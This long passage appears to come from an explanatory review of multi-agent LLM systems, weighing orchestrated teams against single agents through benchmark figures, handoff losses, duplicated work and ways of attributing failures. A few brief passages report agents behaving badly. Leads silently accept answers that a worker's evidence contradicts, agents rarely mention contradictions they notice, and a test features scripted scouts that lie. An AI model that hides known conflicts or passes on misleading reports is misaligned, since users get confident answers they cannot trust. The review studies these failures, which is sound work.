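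Besides tokens, a hidden difference between teams and single agents is the effort developers put into prompts. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same maximum budget for automatic prompt tuning. They compared single model calls with three multi-call methods: revising a draft, choosing the best of three drafts, and debate. In tests of five models on chess, programming and mathematics, the extra calls raised average accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points and used two to four times as many tokens. The gain did not grow with task difficulty, but it varied greatly between models.

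None of these methods has a lead that hands out subtasks, so the numbers don't transfer directly to pipelines. But on the programming problems, a better prompt for a single call raised validation accuracy from 20% to 82%. So a developer who spends months on a team's prompts and a day on the single agent's may mistake the effect of the extra tuning for a benefit of teamwork.

### Five arrangements of the same agents

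The most extensive comparison that includes a lead comes from a group at Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested five arrangements:

- a single agent;
- three independent agents, whose outputs the software joins without comparing them;
- a lead with three workers, which can run up to five rounds;
- three peers who debate for three rounds;
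- a hybrid, in which a lead directs workers that can also exchange messages.

They ran these with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, keeping the tools and task prompts the same. The December 2025 version covered four benchmarks and 180 configurations, and many summaries still repeat those figures. In April 2026 Kim and colleagues added two software benchmarks, bringing the total to 260 configurations. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change from it for two of the arrangements, so −50% means half as many successes.

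| Benchmark | Single agent | Lead and workers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

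Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the benchmarks and team designs, but the result depended on the kind of task. Financial questions divide well, since one worker can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations. In PlanCraft, however, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A led team assigned the crafting to one worker and gave two others unnecessary jobs, researching the recipe and checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

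On the finance questions, agents that worked in parallel with no lead and no messages between them improved on the single agent by 57%, about seven-tenths of the led team's gain. An aggregate would therefore produce most of the study's best result for teams. The lead accounts for at most the remaining three-tenths, and some of that may come from its extra rounds.

The pattern was different on web research. Three agents working separately solved about a third fewer problems than one agent, and adding a lead brought the team back to the single agent's level. The lead clearly helped, but only by making up for the loss from splitting the work. The led team beat the independent agents on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, where each arrangement attempted only 20 tasks per model, too few to give the exception much weight.

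Agents can also get this benefit without a lead. Peers who debated did better than the led team on web research, office tasks and PlanCraft, but worse on finance and software bugs. Over all six benchmarks, the peers succeeded 47.7% of the time, the single agents 46.6%, the led teams 46.3%, the hybrids 45.2% and the independent agents 37.0%. The independent agents, which could not respond to one another's work, did much worse than those that could, directly or through a lead. This fits the evidence from insect colonies, where nestmates adjust to one another without a director.

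Kim and colleagues describe the compute as matched, at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the match was loose. A led team took 27.7 turns on average, and a single agent took 7.2. The two succeeded about equally often, but the team had less than a third as many successes per token, so it must have used roughly three times as many tokens in total. The comparison therefore probably favors the teams, which makes their losses more convincing and the finance gain slightly less so. The fitted curve predicts even more turns for larger teams, about 69 for six agents and 157 for ten.

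### Errors with and without a lead

The study's most quoted figures are Kim and colleagues' estimates that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents, 7.8-fold among debating peers, 5.1-fold in hybrids and 4.4-fold under a lead agent. Kim and colleagues used the token counts in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, so the figures do not mean that a led team gives 4.4 times as many wrong answers. The effect on failed tasks is small. The average success rates imply that independent agents failed about 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and led teams 1.01 times as often. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance in the statistical analysis after Kim and colleagues controlled for the other measures of coordination.

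The rates of particular mistakes are better evidence that a lead corrects its workers. Agents contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases under a lead and 16.8% when they worked independently. They lost track of facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases under a lead and 24.1% without one. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the lead cross-checking the workers' reasoning before combining it. That is plausible, especially for lost facts, since a lead that has read all three reports can notice what one omits.

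The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the lead's checking, though. A led team runs for several rounds, and its workers might have caught some of their own mistakes if a script had told them to try again. Comparing a lead with such a script over the same number of rounds would show how much of the benefit comes from the lead's judgement rather than repetition.

### Do better models need teams less?

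From the same data, Kim and colleagues conclude that additional agents tend to hurt once a single agent already succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The threshold comes from an equation fitted to all 260 results. One term rewards additional agents, and another takes away more of that reward the better the single agent already is. If *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, more agents help as long as

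0.040 − 0.236*P* > 0

This holds while *P* is below about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

Both estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true value could be zero. The *p*-value for 0.236 rises from 0.004 to 0.105 once the analysis allows for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call the saturation effect their most robust finding, but the coefficient that remains significant after the correction reflects a simpler pattern, that teams tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well. The threshold still matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the two software benchmarks. It is best treated as a rule of thumb, and the task's structure can override it. Peers outperformed the single agent on office tasks even though it scored 62.9%, and adding a lead lowered performance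 on Terminal-Bench even though the single agent scored only 34.4%.

Results from newer models are consistent with the rule. On web research, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The best teams scored within two points of each other, and the model with the highest solo score gained least. However, the fitted equation predicted poorly which team would win. It predicted 56% for the hybrid with all three models, but the hybrids scored between 39% and 44%.

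Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report released with this stronger model, compares single-agent and multi-agent setups on BrowseComp. The best single-agent setup scored 83.73% and a multi-agent setup scored 86.57%, a gain of 2.84 points, or about 3.4% in relative terms. The team also gave about a sixth fewer wrong answers. This result shows that a team can add little when one agent already finds most of the answers. The 2025 internal test was a different one, so the drop in relative gain from 90.2% to 3.4% does not measure a trend.

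### Cheaper workers, or no workers

Even where a team no longer outperforms a single agent, it may cost less. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, the Claude developer team recommends using Claude Fable 5 to lead workers running on the cheaper Sonnet 5. On BrowseComp, this pipeline reached 96% of Fable 5's solo performance at 46% of the cost. In another arrangement, Sonnet 5 does the work and consults Fable 5 about once per task. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, that pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost. A comparison with Sonnet 5 working alone would be needed to show how much Fable 5's planning or advice adds.

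Using cheaper, weaker models as workers can make a team perform worse, even under a strong lead. When Kim and colleagues put GPT-5 in charge of workers running on the much weaker GPT-5 nano, the team solved 19% of the web-research problems. With the roles reversed it solved 21%, and a pipeline made entirely of GPT-5 agents solved about 34%. With Gemini and Claude models, too, strong workers under a weak lead did better than weak workers under a strong one.

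*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* gives evidence that the lead matters. A team of 8-billion-parameter agents matched a single 32-billion-parameter agent on GAIA once the lead reasoned before acting, but without reasoning, moving from a single agent to a team gave mixed results. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, because they varied the strength of the lead and the workers, while this comparison depended on whether the lead reasoned. In web research the workers do the reading, so even a lead that reasons well cannot recover a fact that a weak worker overlooked.

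Some teams would do better with no workers at all. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), an October article by Diane Sarkis, describes business customers who gained by folding workers into the main agent. In several deployments, a single agent with skills (sets of instructions that it loads only when a task needs them) frequently gave better results than either a team or one agent with every instruction in a single prompt, and it was often cheaper and faster. One company had about a dozen specialist workers inside a customer-service agent, which slowed the replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Sarkis finds that many companies give each department its own agent, so the pipeline follows the organisation chart instead of the structure of the task.

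The article reports these outcomes without scores, and its customers presumably had something to fix, so it can't show how often folding workers into a single agent helps. Still, the possibility matters for the analogy with organisms. A developer can replace a specialist worker with a page of instructions because the worker was always a general-purpose model, specialized by its brief. A hive's queen could not take over from its foragers, because she cannot forage.

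Anthropic still recommends workers in some cases, such as when a context window is so full that performance measurably falls, or when tasks can run in parallel and nobody needs their working notes afterwards. In both cases, workers let the system read more, and each does what it would do alone. Workers also help when one agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions to manage. Verification differs from all of these because the worker has to respond to what another agent produced. A verifier starts with a fresh context, without the reasoning that led to the draft, so it may catch a mistake that the writer would make again. How much it helps depends on this separation and on whether the lead acts on what it finds.

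## Do the workers' results fit together?

A verifier is useful because it reads what another agent wrote. Most workers don't read each other's work, so if their reports fit together, it is because of the lead's briefs, habits the workers share as copies of one model, or repairs the lead makes afterwards.

### Workers that do the same search

According to ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, the lead in Anthropic's Research system could at first send workers one-line briefs, such as an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. Without more detail, workers repeated one another's searches, left gaps or failed to find what they needed. Anthropic then had the lead give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

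A longer brief isn't necessarily more specific. Teaching slides from UT Austin contrast "Research subagents and tell me what matters. Be thorough." with a brief that asks for the measured costs of agent teams, from official Anthropic sources only, in at most five claims with supporting passages, and tells the worker to stop at three sources. Two workers given the vague brief would probably start from the same pages. Developers can also check for repetition before any worker starts. *OrchBench* (2026) automatically checks task plans and limits near-duplicate pairs to 8% among the subtasks in a plan's widest parallel layer.

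Duplication can make a pipeline look faster than it is. Researchers often measure the benefit of parallel work by dividing the total number of steps by the length of the longest branch. If three workers take 40 steps each, the total is 120 and the speed-up is 3. If two of those workers run the same 40 steps, the speed-up is still 3, although only 80 of the steps are distinct. For this reason, *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) reports speed-up alongside answer quality and total tokens.

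*ArcticSwarm* (2026) gives an idea of how much overlap a lead has to remove. Its experimenters ran Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model, twenty times independently on questions from the web-research test BrowseComp-Plus and compared the documents each run retrieved. For any two runs, they divided the number of documents that both found by the number that at least one found. The average was about 0.178, which means that two runs with 100 documents each would share about 30. They estimate that the twenty runs were worth only about 4.6 fully separate ones. The standard formula for correlated samples gives the same figure:

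*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) = 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.178) ≈ 4.6

By this formula, no number of extra runs would be worth more than 1/0.178, or about 5.6. Any competent search would presumably have to read some of the shared documents, so not all of the overlap is waste.

Copies of one model also tend to make similar choices when the task leaves the choice open. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half the agents built either ray tracers (programs that draw scenes by simulating light) or compilers able to compile themselves. These agents could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures.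 Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and underlying model, so agents that match on all three will act alike.

If three copies of a model read the same sources and return the same conclusion, their agreement gives the lead weaker evidence than agreement among three people would, because one shared misreading can account for all three reports. Giving each worker different material reduces this problem.

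Agents can duplicate work even when they can see what the others have finished. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines two coding agents that shared notes but had no lead to assign their work. Within 13 minutes, both had built the same two features. They started on the first before either could see the other's attempt. One agent had claimed the second in the notes, but the other would have learned of this only by rereading the right note.

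A worker can also repeat itself. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) finds that in two coding systems, BOAD and HyperAgent, a large share of the output comes from turns in which a worker rereads part of a file. The worker then quotes or paraphrases the passage again in its answer to the lead. The paper's figure is an upper limit on repetition because it counts all the text written on these turns, and some of that text may be new reasoning.

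Some overlap is useful, though. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent did not know that any scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The agent was in much the same position as a lead, and it could catch the liar only because the reports overlapped. A lead loses this check if it divides the work so that no two workers examine the same thing.

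### Choices that no one wrote down

The recycling-law pipeline divides its work this way, since no two workers cover the same country. Suppose the user asks which country requires the largest share of car batteries to be recycled. The worker covering Germany and India counts a battery as recycled once it enters a recycling plant. The worker covering Japan and South Korea counts only the material that comes out. Both definitions are reasonable, and each comes from the statutes that worker read.

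In this invented case, the reports give 60% for Germany and 45% for Japan, so the lead writes that Germany is stricter. But if German plants must recover 70% of what they take in, the German figure under the definition used for Japan is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, and Japan is stricter. The lead can't see why the tables can't be merged, because each has a column headed "recycled" and the definitions stayed in the workers' context windows. The reports also don't contradict each other, since figures for two different countries can both be true. If both workers had covered Germany, the lead would have had 60% and 42% for the same country, and so a reason to question the figures.

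Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, based a general argument on such unstated choices in his June 2025 essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, lists its two principles: agents should share full traces instead of individual messages, and every action carries implicit decisions, which produce bad results when they conflict. Yan argued that developers should by default rule out any design that breaks either principle.

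Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One worker builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that doesn't belong in either game. The obvious correction is to give both workers the whole task. They have it in the second version, which Floyd retells in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*. Both parts are then recognisably Flappy Bird, but their visual styles differ because neither worker can see what the other is making. Floyd concludes that the problem all along was that each part depended on decisions made in the others, not that the workers lacked context. That fits the second version better than the first, where a worker that knew it was copying Flappy Bird probably wouldn't have drawn Mario's world.

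The Flappy Bird case is hypothetical, but the same fault appears in logs of actual runs. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a run in which one worker wrote code that returned a file's permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The two forms can mean the same thing, since permissions are written in base eight, where 755 equals 493 in decimal. Other tests assumed different inputs for the same functions. The first test of the combined program produced nine failures, which the lead had to reconcile. Neither worker had made a mistake by its own standard. Running the software exposed the clash, but no test would have failed over two meanings of "recycled".

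Sections of prose written in parallel can also fail to fit together. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, describes this problem in *Open Deep Research* (2025), an account of its open-source research agent. In earlier versions, workers wrote the sections of the final report in parallel. This was fast, but the reports were "disjoint", which LangChain attributed to poor coordination among the section writers, citing Cognition's argument. LangChain kept the parallel research but gave all the writing to one model call, which receives the research plan and every worker's findings.

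LangChain kept the workers for research because a single agent had problems with it. When one agent compared the approaches of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to AI safety, every search returned a long block of text about all three companies, and the agent had to follow three lines of inquiry in one context window. It also searched less deeply on each topic before stopping. LangChain gives no scores for either change, so its account is good evidence that the problem exists but weaker evidence of how much the single writer helped.

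Many developers have concluded that agents can safely read in parallel but should not write in parallel. The recycling example is an exception, because its workers did not write to anything shared and their results still conflicted. Floyd notes that such conflicts can arise among readers when a task is so vague that each has to decide what it means.

### What handoffs lose

Details get lost when the lead writes the workers' briefs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, and its own agent for this task uses a lead that delegates coding. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead had the name of a data field that the program needed to read but left it out of every worker's brief. In one case, the worker's code tried "content", "data" and "b64" instead of the real name, "file_data", so a program meant to review contracts never read the contract.

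Most of these losses came in compliance review, where the affected builds averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The lead was told to "Include relevant context" but not to copy the exact specification. The true rate of loss is at least 9.9%, because a detail that reached the worker only after it had written the code counts as the worker's error rather than a loss.

Losses on the way up are harder to see. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* states formally what one agent's message to the next should preserve. If *M* is the sender's full record, *m* the message, *X* the receiver's own subtask and *Y* the result the receiver has to produce, a good message makes this quantity as small as possible:

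I(*M*; *m*) − *β* · I(*m*; *Y* | *X*)

The first term measures how much of the record the message carries, and the second measures how much it helps the receiver. The weight *β* should be larger for stronger models, because they can use a rich message, while noise confuses weaker models more easily.

A worker writing a return report can easily reduce the first term, but it often cannot estimate the second, because it hasn't been told what *Y* is. If its brief never mentions a comparison among six countries, a worker has no basis for ranking the definition of "recycled" above a dozen other definitions in the same statute. LangChain's workers make an extra model call at the end to clean up their findings, which keeps failed searches and irrelevant pages out of the lead's context window. But this also leaves the decision about relevance to an agent that has researched only one sub-topic.

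Condensing information repeatedly does more damage than condensing it once. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents worked one after another in the same simulated world, and each left its successor a 300-character note. The paper separated the causes of the loss on the ten worlds where each model lost most. A fresh agent with the complete record did about as well as the agent that had lived through it. When the note was written with the full record at hand, the next agent lost 0.72 to 0.92 marks. When the writer had only the previous note and its own experience, the next agent lost a further 1.82 marks with gpt-6.1-sol (70% of that model's total loss) and 1.08 with gpt-6-astra (82%).

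The sizes of these losses don't carry over to pipelines, because return reports are many times longer than 300 characters and the experiment picked out the worst worlds. The pattern is still a reason for concern in trees of agents, where a middle worker condenses reports whose sources it has never opened. A lead does the same when it writes second-round briefs from first-round reports.

Sometimes the lead receives a finding but the answer doesn't reflect it. *PARSER* (2026) cuts a long text into chunks and gives each worker one chunk and a question. In one exchange, workers variously returned François Coli, Charles Nungesser together with Coli, and Jean Metzinger. The lead kept Nungesser and Coli as candidates and sent out new questions about both. In another, the lead accepted a short, direct answer, Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark, although another worker had returned evidence against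 it. The lead could not open the passage behind either report. Such failures were occasional, and in other cases the lead asked again and reconciled the evidence.

Citations help with this. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a research system with the same division of knowledge, has its workers cite their sources, because without citations the lead cannot tell a well-supported conclusion from an invented one. The lead must also check the workers' reports. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test in which agents operate computers, some workers' reports conflicted with what was visible on the screen. Weaker models followed the misleading text, while stronger models looked at the screen, cited what they saw, and scored 31 to 65 percentage points higher.

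Even a lead that notices a conflict may not report it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave single agents stored memories that contradicted their stored instructions, and the agents mentioned the contradiction in roughly one run in twenty. The paper did not test teams, but if leads behave similarly, the user who asked about batteries would get 60% and 45% side by side with no warning, even when the lead had noticed the two definitions.

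### Facts that only one member holds

Psychologists have long studied human groups whose members hold different facts. Discussion tends to settle on what everyone already knows, and people either keep their private facts to themselves or stop pressing them once the others agree. Anthropic ran this kind of test, called a hidden profile, on its own models in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options in hiring, investing or buying property, then voted. Each model completed 400 episodes.

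The way facts are divided among a group's members can mislead them. Suppose all four members know the same three advantages of house A, and each also knows a different advantage of house B. Each member knows three advantages of A and only one of B, although the group as a whole knows four advantages of B.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, whereas single agents with all the facts came close to 100%. If a majority means at least three votes, four agents voting at random would have chosen the better option 31% of the time. Most of the groups therefore did little or no better than chance, and some did clearly worse because their shared evidence favored the worse option. Every group collectively had the facts it needed, so the failures came from not bringing them out and giving them enough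 weight.

These groups had no lead, so the result doesn't measure orchestrator–worker pipelines. A pipeline could do better or worse than these groups, depending on what the workers send. The lead doesn't hold a vote, and if each worker sends it every fact, it is in the same position as the single agent that scored close to 100%. But if workers send only a verdict, each would recommend house A, and the lead would see unanimous support for the worse choice. Anthropic's scenarios would make a good test of a lead if an experimenter ran them twice, once with workers that return all their facts and once with workers that return a recommendation and a short summary.

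### Remedies, and what they do to the group

The easiest remedy is to write more precise briefs. For the recycling question, one added sentence defining "recycled" as material recovered as a share of batteries sold would have been enough. But the lead writes the briefs before anyone has read the statutes, so it would have to predict the clash. A standing instruction for workers to state the definition behind every figure would rely less on such predictions.

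A lead can also divide the work so that workers have little to conflict over. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project to put mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, the lead gave three to five workers separate sets of files, merged their changes and checked the whole, all without being told to. This is sensible management, but each worker does what it would have done alone, so neither sharper briefs nor separate files make the group more integrated.

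A single writer gives the result one style and one set of definitions. Yan described this as a goal for Cognition's products in an interview published by jxnl.co, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), saying users should feel they are talking to "one continuous decision maker". In April 2026 Yan revised the company's advice. Cognition now finds that, among multi-agent systems, "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute intelligence but only one writes at a time. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production*, which summarizes the revision, says Cognition still regards loose swarms of negotiating agents as mostly a distraction.

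When a single writer makes the report coherent, that coherence comes from the writer and not from the workers. The workers supply material, as search engines do, which makes the pipeline more like one agent with tools. A single writer can also hide a conflict between the workers' results instead of resolving it. It can put 60% and 45% into one smooth paragraph, which a reader may trust more than two tables that obviously don't match.

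An agent that combines everyone's findings can discover something that no worker could have found. Cognition's *Agentic MapReduce* (2026) describes a security scanner in which a fixed program, not a model, decides which code each worker inspects. A final agent then removes duplicate findings and reconciles the rest. In one example, one worker finds that a program leaks users' ID numbers, and another finds a way to run code on the server that requires such an ID. Together, these flaws let an outsider take over the server. This is synergy in the sense that the combined findings contain information that neither worker has alone. But the final agent reads only the workers' conclusions, so it would miss the attack if a worker judged the leaked ID too minor to report. Cognition then has a fresh agent test each serious finding on a running copy of the program, which makes a false combination easier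 to catch than a missed one.

Sharing full traces goes further than either remedy, and the handover experiment supports it, since fresh agents with the complete record lost nothing. But full traces take up more of the lead's attention. In the recycling example, the lead would read 450,000 tokens instead of 4,500. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Rahul Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that a worker's real value is what it keeps out of the lead's context. Cognition's own practice is mixed. Its reviewing agent deliberately starts without the coding agent's history, and according to ZenML it finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, 58% of them severe.

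Traces also arrive too late for workers that run at the same time. In 2025, Yan proposed running them in sequence, so that the second sees everything the first did. The worker on Japan would then see the definition already in use and could follow it or object. This is the first remedy that brings some integration, because what one worker learns changes how another behaves. But the adjustment is one-way, since the earlier worker cannot respond, and the pipeline loses the time it saved by working in parallel.

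Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a later system in which the lead can read its workers' full traces, correct them partway through a task and use what it learns to divide the next one better. A lead that read both workers' traces could have noticed that they defined "recycled" differently. This is closer supervision, but the workers still can't adjust to one another unless the lead notices the need. ZenML reports that Cognition still considers it an open problem how a worker can pass on a discovery that should change what the other workers are doing. The problem will probably matter more on longer jobs. *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026) reports that Cognition now sells Devin Bots, which oversee software projects for days or weeks.

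Anthropic's game-building swarms show that agents can avoid conflicts by working separately rather than by coordinating. The experimenters measured what fraction of the agents' proposed changes entered the common program, and how much of each agent's files other agents had written. Groups of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked in the same files, but most of their changes were never accepted, often because they conflicted. In runs with 80 agents, these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but they did so by hardly editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared a good deal of code while keeping the rate of accepted changes high. Some models are therefore capable of something like mutual adjustment. But the Sonnet 5 agents' game was as poor as the others, so agents can build on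 one another's code without producing a good whole.

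## Where do lead and workers break down?

Failure attribution is the task of finding the mistake that caused a pipeline's wrong answer. An investigator has to search a trace of everything the agents wrote and did, which often runs to thousands of lines. The task bears on integration because an investigator should be able to attribute a managed aggregate's failures to one of its parts, whereas a more integrated group might fail in ways that no single part does.

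Four studies help show where language-model leads and workers break down. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into types, and most later work starts from its list. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) divides the blame between leads and workers. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, August 2026) measures how far planted faults spread. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) covers failed debates, some of them under a supervisor.

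| Study | Groups | Tasks | Models | Who assigned the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | seven open-source systems, four with a lead | programming, mathematics, errands across several apps, general questions | mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3 | people for the first 150 or so traces, then OpenAI's o1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | four systems, all with a lead | web research, browsing, coding, questions about stored documents | GPT-4o as lead, GPT-4 and GPT-4o as workers | people |
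| Chen and colleagues | one agent working through a chain of stages | arithmetic, also reworded as a loan approval | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with checks on Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 | exact match with a known answer |
| Pitre and colleagues | debates among three to seven agents | finance, medicine, ethics, coding, multi-step questions | seven open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters | mainly GPT-5.4-nano, checked against people |

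Most models in the two studies of real leads date from 2024 or earlier, so the studies' failure counts are a better guide to what kinds of failure occur than to how often current leads fail.

### Fourteen types of failure

Cemri and colleagues started without categories. Annotators read more than 150 traces from five systems, noted whatever went wrong, and compared notes until new traces stopped producing new types. This took each of them over 20 hours. Three annotators then labelled the same five traces separately, and at first they hardly agreed. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

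κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. The first round gave a kappa of 0.24. The annotators rewrote, merged and split their definitions, tried again on other traces, and reached 0.88. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed 94% of the time. They then had o1 label traces automatically. Its labels agreed with the experts' with a kappa of 0.77, or 0.79 on two systems and two tests not used to build the list.

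The latest version of the paper, from October 2025, covers 1,642 traces. It attributes 44.2% of failures to system design, such as agents disobeying the task's instructions or not knowing when to stop, 32.3% to misalignment between agents, and 23.5% to checking the result. An April 2025 version, based on about 200 traces, gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, and later papers still repeat figures derived from it. For example, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace 79% of failures to specification and coordination "rather than" to the limits of the underlying models. That is the sum of the two larger April classes, and the October equivalent is 76.5%. Neither figure rules out model limits as a cause, because a better model would presumably disobey fewer instructions.

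Four of the seven systems had a lead in the sense used here. HyperAgent has a planner that directs specialised coding agents, AppWorld has a supervisor over agents for services such as Gmail and Spotify, and Magentic-One and OpenManus work similarly. Of the other three, MetaGPT passes work along an assembly line, ChatDev moves through the phases of a software project, and AG2 is a toolkit for building agents. The published shares pool all seven systems, so they don't show how leads fail. In the April version, three systems with a lead failed on 62% to 87% of tasks, and three without one failed on 41% to 67%. But the systems mostly faced different tests, and Cemri and colleagues warn against comparing them.

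The list also classifies failures by type without identifying which agent caused them. The class for misalignment between agents includes withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. It also includes drifting off the task and acting against one's own reasoning, both of which an agent can do when working alone. Other types depend on how developers connect the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the list with failures among agents that keep private records, and concludes that lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps do not arise when each agent holds its own context. This seems too strong for repeated steps, since a worker can run the same search twice within its own context window.

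### How often is the lead at fault?

Zhu and colleagues found that, across their four systems, the lead was responsible for an average of 67.7% of failures and the workers for 32.3% (32.4% in the paper's main text). The lead's share was highest, at 79.0%, in a system that answers questions from stored documents, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports or chose a poor search strategy. The workers' share was highest in web browsing, at 36.2%, because of broken image addresses and unexpected page content.

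The annotators could choose only between planning and routing errors, which counted against the lead, and tool-use errors, which counted against the workers. If a worker finds the right statute but misreads it, the error fits neither category well. Zhu and colleagues don't report the number of failed runs or the agreement between annotators, so it is hard to know how much the 67.7% would change with different annotators.

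Even accurate labels would not show that leads make more mistakes than workers. Suppose that in 100 runs the workers make a serious mistake in 30 and the lead makes one in 20 others. The lead repairs 20 of the workers' mistakes, but nobody repairs the lead's. The lead then causes 20 of the 30 failed runs, even though the workers made mistakes more often. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this effect and add that each repair increases the lead's load, so a worker's mistake can cause the lead to fail several steps later.

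One of their experiments supports this. They measured how uncertain the lead was about which worker to call next, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the lead chooses worker *i*. It is zero when the lead is certain, and about 2.8 bits when all seven workers are equally likely. They then fitted a curve to *H* over the course of a run, part of it a wave that dies away as the lead settles on a plan. When they replaced the workers' outputs with clean, correct evidence, the fitted height of the wave fell from 3.16 to 0.49. When they inserted misleading signals, it rose to 9.85. (The height is a parameter of the curve, so it can exceed the 2.8 bits that the entropy itself cannot.) Much of what looks like indecision in the lead is therefore a response to what the workers send.

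Leads also cause some failures themselves. When GPT-5 was the lead, lowering its reasoning effort from high to low cut its token use by about 69% and raised its rate of correct steps from 25.1% to 30.2%. Zhu and colleagues think that long reasoning crowds the workers' reports out of the model's attention. In the GAIA comparison, however, a small lead did better when it reasoned before acting. The two results could both hold if some reasoning helps a lead and a great deal of it hurts, but neither study varied the amount finely enough to show how much is best.

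The October study seems at first to show that the lead is also to blame. Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 debates, of which 3,543 ended in a wrong answer. They examined the 3,211 failed debates that went beyond one round and found a "moderator or hierarchy failure" in 1,379 (42.9%). On the six question sets that did not involve coding, the label applied to 42.5% of failed debates and 12.0% of successful ones.

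However, the label covers much more than bad leadership. In a standard debate, the moderator did not intervene and chose the final answer only if the agents hadn't agreed by the last round. A supervisor questioned and guided the agents only in the hierarchical runs. The largest subtype, with 856 debates, is unstable coordination, in which the group drifts or flips between answers. Weak oversight accounts for 348 debates and a bad final selection for 219. Even if those two never overlap, a supervising or selecting agent clearly failed in at most 567 debates, or 18%. In matched comparisons on the same questions, adding a supervisor made the groups flip between answers less often but didn't reduce failures overall.

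Labels of this kind also need care because successful groups make mistakes too. Pitre and colleagues had a model look for errors in 500 successful debates without telling it the outcome, and it found at least one in 91.2%. An error in a failed trace may therefore be unrelated to the failure. The failed debates were labelled on the assumption that something had gone wrong, which probably inflates the contrast with the successful ones, so Pitre and colleagues rely only on large gaps.

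Their automatic labels matched those of human annotators well, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and spurious labels) of 0.91 for broad classes and 0.84 for narrow ones. Not every automatic judge is this reliable. When *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of agents, gave several models the same final responses and correct answers, the models could still disagree about the precise cause of a failure.

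### How far does a mistake travel?

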